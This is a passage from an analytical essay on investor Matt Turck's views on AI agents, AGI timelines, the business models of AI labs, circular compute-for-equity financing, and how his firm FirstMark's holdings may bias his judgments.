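One guest, Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer of the French AI company Mistral, doubted that more autonomy was the right goal. He told Turck in February 2026 that trust mattered more, and he preferred robust workflows to unpredictable agents. This is sensible where errors have serious consequences, because fixing the sequence of steps in advance gives the model fewer chances to go wrong.

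Two of Turck's guests also disagreed about how much of an agent's ability will end up inside the model, and each predicted that the part his own company makes would matter most. Developers surround a model with a "harness", software that gives it tools, files and instructions. Turck asked Dubois whether models would eventually absorb the harness. Dubois thought a general-purpose harness wouldn't last. He thought a specialized one could raise a product's reliability from, say, 80% to 85%, but would need retuning for each new model. Harrison Chase, who runs the agent software company LangChain, had told Turck in March that the real frontier was moving from the model to the software around it.

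In February 2026, Turck announced on *MAD Blog* an investment in Daytona, a startup that provides computers for agents to work on, and predicted that every AI agent would need a computer "in the next decade". This is one of his few forecasts about agents with a timeframe, and he made it while explaining why he had invested in a company that would benefit if he was right.

### Whose AGI dates are they?

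The forecast dates on Turck's podcast come from his guests. Douglas said in October 2025 that AI might be only two to three years from human-level performance on most tasks people do at a computer, or late 2027 to late 2028. That would be close to AGI if the term covers only intellectual work.

Three weeks later Julian Schrittwieser, also of Anthropic, made a more aggressive forecast in The MAD Podcast's *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* (2025). He expected agents to work autonomously for a full day by 2026 and to have expert-level breadth by 2027. He was extending a trend in which the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every three to four months. At that rate, task length grows 8 to 16 times in a year, enough to go from one hour to a full working day. The inference from long tasks to broad expertise is weaker, because an agent could work on software for a week and still be poor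 at law.

Turck was more cautious when he spoke for himself. He told Dubois that it was "incredibly hard to make predictions about AI years out", and asked only whether the next 12 to 24 months would bring steady progress or something more like a discontinuity. Dubois expected smooth progress overall, with sudden jumps in particular fields. Later in the interview, Turck asked whether models would absorb startups' applications "as we get closer to AGI". In 2024 he had asked whether AI was heading toward AGI at all, so he now seemed to take the direction for granted. But a passing phrase in a question is weak evidence of a settled view, and it doesn't show how far away he thought AGI was.

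In October 2026 Turck hosted the investor Nathan Benaich on *The MAD Podcast*. Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* had just ended with the prediction "AGI in 2027", and Turck put the date in the episode's title with a question mark. According to Turck's notes, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on models, up from under 1% in February. Benaich still saw an obstacle in "research taste", the judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.

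## How does he judge the labs' claims and the money behind them?

Turck judges the labs mostly as businesses. He asks whether they have revenue, whether customers stay, whether companies use the products daily, and whether rivals can easily catch up. From the answers he can learn whether a lab would have a business without AGI, but not how near AGI is. The leading labs earn far more revenue now than when he raised these questions in 2024. It is less clear that revenue can grow fast enough to cover what they have agreed to spend.

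### AGI as a label

In *MAD 2023, Part I*, Turck (2023) gave research labs on his map an AGI label, which described their goal without judging whether they would reach it. A split between commercial and nonprofit research replaced the label in 2024, based on a lab's legal form, which outsiders can check. OpenAI, the most prominent lab, fit this split badly because it was then a nonprofit that controlled a business. Turck counted that "very unusual" structure among the market's risks.

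The labs went on using AGI to raise money. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (March 2025) announced $40 billion of investment at a valuation of $300 billion, including the new money. The short announcement also reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, but gave no milestone for progress toward AGI. An investor with Turck's habits would start from the user count and ask how many of those people pay for ChatGPT and how long they keep using it.

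### Was 2023 a "headfake"?

Turck wrote in 2024 that AI was in its third hype cycle in little more than a decade. The first followed the 2012 ImageNet contest, and the second came with a fashion for chatbots around 2017. He thought the third, which ChatGPT set off, was intense enough to feel like a bubble. He said this was partly because the technology was impressive and ordinary people could try it for themselves, and partly because venture capitalists had plenty of money left to invest while almost everything else in technology was depressed.

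Turck asked whether 2023 had been a "headfake", or misleading sign. Revenue was evidence that it hadn't. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, Anthropic was forecasting $850 million for 2024, and the image generator Midjourney had made $200 million with about 40 staff and no outside investment.

He questioned who was buying AI and why. Companies had paid for many trial projects from experimental budgets, and some executives may have bought AI mainly to avoid looking slow. Consumers often tried an AI app and then dropped it. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion to build a chatbot and then let Microsoft absorb its team, which made Turck wonder whether the world needed another chatbot.

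The customer losses that concern Turck are easy to underrate because they hardly show in the early figures. Suppose two apps each sign up 1,000 paying customers a month, and one loses 10% of its customers every month while the other loses 2%. After six months they have about 4,700 and 5,700 customers. But the first app can never get past 10,000, because at that size it loses as many customers as it gains, while the second can reach 50,000. An investor who sees only the first six months could pay nearly the same price for both.

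For Anthropic, at least, 2023 was not a false signal of demand. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. That quarter's revenue was 20 times what the company had forecast for all of 2024. Experimental budgets are unlikely to explain growth on that scale. Total revenue doesn't show how long customers stay, though, and *Bubble & Build* (Turck and Kabeer, 2025) still mentioned "retention concerns" about fast-growing AI companies in October 2025.

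### Do the labs have a lasting advantage?

Turck was troubled in 2024 that no lab seemed able to keep a lead in performance. Newer models from Anthropic and Google had overtaken GPT-4, the rankings changed every few weeks, and free models from Meta and Mistral were catching up. Investors had earlier assumed that only one or two companies would ever have the expertise to build large language models. By 2024 Turck could name more than half a dozen startups building them, besides the teams at Google and Meta.

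If models are interchangeable, customers buy the cheapest. Turck thought a price war had already begun, because specialist companies were running the free models at low cost and customers could switch easily. The labs' costs remained high. He cited press reports that Anthropic was paying more than half of its revenue to cloud companies to run its models.

He compared the labs with the cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which attract and keep customers with applications and tools but make their money on computing and storage that is much the same everywhere. A lab could likewise sell a commodity model inside a product that people don't want to leave, so he didn't conclude that the labs were bad businesses. One weakness of the comparison is that the cloud companies own the data centers they charge for, while Anthropic was renting.

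OpenAI was following this strategy more aggressively than anyone, and Turck wondered whether it was trying to do too much. At its developer conference in November 2023, it had set out to sell models, infrastructure, consumer search, business software, analytics, developer tools and a marketplace. He noted that there are precedents for such ambition when an early leader has almost unlimited capital. But he took the marketplace's disappointing results and a period of "laziness" in ChatGPT as signs that OpenAI faced the same business constraints as everyone else. He also expected strain with Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI while backing its rivals Mistral and Inflection.

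Turck took up the subject again in May 2025 with the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in The MAD Podcast's *AI Eats the World*. Evans argued that the leading language models were starting to look like commodities, and the two discussed whether brand and distribution were the real defenses against competitors. ChatGPT was at the top of the App Store charts, while Claude and the search startup Perplexity were barely known outside Silicon Valley. OpenAI had just hired a chief executive for applications, which is consistent with it expecting to compete on products as much as on models.

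Evans went further when he returned to the MAD Podcast in March 2026. In *Benedict Evans* (2026), he argued that foundation models have no network effects, meaning that the product doesn't get better for one user because others join. Phone and social networks do get better this way, which is why rivals find them so hard to dislodge. He also called OpenAI's usage "a mile wide, inch deep" and doubted that a better model would fix that.

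Evans is persuasive about consumers, but the App Store was a poor guide to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's app barely registered there in May 2025, yet about 16 months later the company was bringing in $17 billion in revenue a quarter. Companies selling similar models can evidently bring in very large revenues while demand is growing this fast, but it is less certain that they can make large profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, so the loss doesn't by itself show that competition had forced its prices down.

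### Circular deals and the railroad argument

Turck's sharpest warning in 2024 was about cloud and chip companies investing in AI startups partly by giving them computing power in exchange for shares. He wrote that many of these "compute for equity" deals were not fully understood or disclosed, and might involve round-tripping, in which a company's own money comes back to it as sales.

For example, a cloud company might invest $1 billion in a lab, which then spends the money renting the company's servers. The company can report $1 billion in sales and the lab can report a large funding round, though no outside customer has paid for anything. The lab does real work on the servers, and the deal makes sense if it goes on to sell what it builds, but until then neither figure is evidence of demand.

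The practice was central to the market. Turck listed Microsoft, Google and Nvidia as the three most active AI investors of 2023, and all three sell computing power or the chips behind it. He pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how much of these investments was cash. His warning was more about poor disclosure than known abuse, since he didn't single out any deal as improper or estimate how much revenue was circular.

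It has held up well. Twenty months later, CFA Institute's *The Two AI Stories* (2025) warned that an increasing share of reported growth depended on circular financing among chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers, which could exaggerate demand. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* compared the deals with the late 1990s, when internet suppliers and their customers propped up one another's share prices. It also included the reply from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the growth in demand was structural, not speculative. Huang knows more about chip orders than almost anyone, but circular financing would inflate those orders.

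Turck applied the same tests to CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips to AI developers. In *Quick S-1 Teardown*, Turck and Kabeer (2025) reviewed its filing to list on the stock market. They called its growth explosive, but worried about its reliance on Microsoft as a customer and Nvidia as a partner, its $7.9 billion of debt, and its dependence on a "sudden and unproven market wave". Fortune's *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO* (2025) reported that more than half of its $1.9 billion in revenue came from a single customer. Its debt was therefore about four times a year's revenue.

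Investors seem to have shared some of these worries. CoreWeave had hoped to raise about $4 billion in its IPO but raised $1.5 billion, according to Fortune's *In CoreWeave’s lackluster IPO* (2025). The IPO still valued the company at about $19 billion, more than seven times the $2.5 billion valuation in Turck's 2024 list of deals.

In their October 2025 landscape, Turck and Kabeer accepted that there was a bubble but argued that it could still be useful. "Bubbles can be silly; they also finance railroads," they wrote. They reasoned that someone has to speculate, because companies must pay for data centers and staff before customers arrive. They thought 1999 was a poor comparison, since AI companies had real revenue and often impressive growth. But they said demand would have to materialize "in a big way", and noted that habits change slowly and adoption was uneven. As of April 2026, Turck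 had not announced a newer edition of the landscape.

The railroad comparison is more comforting for society than for investors, because a railroad can be useful for a century after its investors have lost their money. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, describes a similar distinction between a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves something useful behind, and a "bad" speculative one. He thinks the AI boom is probably both. AI chips also age much faster than track. The buildings and power connections may outlast a crash, but the chips will lose much of their value if demand takes five or ten years to catch up.

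### If progress stopped

Turck ended his 2024 discussion of a plateau by suggesting that it might matter less to founders and investors than people assumed. If progress stopped tomorrow, he wrote, there would still be "years of business opportunity" in applying existing models across industries.

This is a good argument for startups that build applications. A company that sells software to insurers, for example, needs time to fit a model into the way insurers work, connect it to their data and catch its mistakes, whatever the labs are doing. It doesn't need a better model every six months. A pause would even help in some ways, because other labs would catch up with the best model and its price would fall. The startup would also no longer risk the next model making its product unnecessary.

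In *Is SaaS dead?*, Turck gave another reason for optimism about such companies. He said that customers who try to build their own specialized software will find it a headache, and that OpenAI and Microsoft can't or don't want to build hundreds of industry-specific applications. He labeled these "unedited Saturday morning thoughts", but they match his longer essay, where he advised startups that rely on someone else's model to pick a specific problem and stay out of the big companies' "kill zone".

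One difficulty is that established software companies can put the same models into products that customers already own. After Adobe and Microsoft released many AI features in one week of 2023, Turck joked that the two companies had killed all the generative AI startups, and added that he was only "sort of" kidding. He described incumbents as "absolutely not lazy" in The Joe Reis Show's *The 2025 MAD Landscape w/ Matt Turck* (2025). The other difficulty is that Turck himself considered the models of April 2024 too brittle for agents. If models had stopped improving then, companies would still have had the uses he named as easy (coding assistants, company search and customer service chatbots), but much less of the automation that came later.

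Investors hadn't clearly favored application companies by 2026 either. In May, a speaker in Milken Institute's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) said model developers and computing companies had added $8 trillion in market value since January, but thought "the jury is out" on services and applications. Market value reflects what investors expect to earn, so this is evidence of their confidence, not of which companies will end up with the profits.

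Turck's claim is much weaker for the labs, because they have made commitments that only rapid growth can pay for. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $68 billion a year. Fortune reported that the company had also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

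The comparison makes Anthropic's finances look worse than they are, since the payments are spread over time and its revenue was still growing by about 47% from one quarter to the next. If annual revenue started at $68 billion and grew 25% a year, the total would pass $895 billion in about six and a half years, or in five years at 50% growth. But Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other costs out of that revenue, so its finances are tighter than these sums suggest.

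A plateau would threaten that growth. Customers pay a premium for the best model, and if it stopped improving, competitors and free models would catch up. Prices would fall, which would help application startups but reduce the labs' revenue, while the labs' computing bills stayed the same. A lab could save money by training fewer new models and could sell more of what it has, but at falling prices it would need a great many new customers. Turck limited his claim to "the startup ecosystem", so he may not have had the labs in mind, but they were startups too, and he had just listed the billions that investors had put into them.

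The number of potential new customers depends partly on how quickly large companies adopt AI. Turck estimated in 2024 that adoption would take three to five years rather than one, so it should finish between spring 2027 and spring 2029. He had seen companies start to pay for AI from their ordinary operating budgets, but they still lacked skilled staff, worried about made-up answers and couldn't say what return they were getting.

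In 2026, the rollout of AI is well under way but far from finished. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reported that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The first figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that covers many small firms, while Turck was writing about the world's 2,000 or so largest companies. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

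He was right that one year would not be enough. Three years now looks too short if "deployment" means AI makes a visible difference to most large companies' profits, but five is still possible. Slow adoption supports his claim that there are years of work left in existing models, but it is bad for anyone who has to pay for data centers in the meantime.

### What FirstMark owns

FirstMark does not appear to hold shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier lab. In his 2024 essay, Turck put an asterisk after the names of FirstMark's companies, including Synthesia and the data science company Dataiku, but not after OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. That doesn't rule out a later or indirect purchase. Turck also joked that one of his resolutions for 2024 was to buy a single OpenAI share at the $86 billion valuation and then call himself an "early believer and investor", which suggests that FirstMark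 had no stake in OpenAI at the time.

Turck has been fairly open about his financial interests. In 2023 he warned readers that "we're VCs, so we have a bias towards startups". When he wrote about the data company Databricks buying the AI startup MosaicML, he said he had invested in neither. He has also written that FirstMark led early funding rounds for Dataiku in 2016 and Synthesia in 2021.

Turck's investments bias his judgment even though he discloses them. FirstMark mostly owns companies that use models or supply the tools around them, such as Daytona, which sells computers for agents. These companies do better if models are cheap and interchangeable and if businesses keep finding new uses for them. So when Turck argues that no lab can hold a lead, or that a plateau would leave years of opportunity, he is describing conditions that would benefit his portfolio. His warnings about compute-for-equity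 deals and overpriced young companies are more credible, because a loss of confidence in AI would hurt his own investments.

FirstMark also gains when the labs do well. Turck announced an investment in Lago, a billing company whose customers include Mistral. In December 2025 he announced another in Gradium, a voice AI company.

H, a Paris startup that builds models and agents, is the closest FirstMark has come to backing a frontier lab. Tech.eu's *Ex-Deepmind employees raise $220M for "AGI" model* (2024) named FirstMark among the investors and described H as a challenger in the race toward AGI. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises FirstMark Capital on US$220 Million Seed Fundraising of H Company* (2024) confirms that FirstMark took part in the round, which came a few months after H's founding and was the largest seed financing in France up to then.

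Tech.eu's report came out seven weeks after Turck's essay listing the warning signs of a hype cycle. Those signs included startups run by teams of AI researchers and big rounds at "eye-watering valuations for very young companies". H fit much of that description. It had no product when it raised the money. Fortune (2024) reported that H opened its first agent for testing that November and that, by the company's own figures, the agent beat its competitors.
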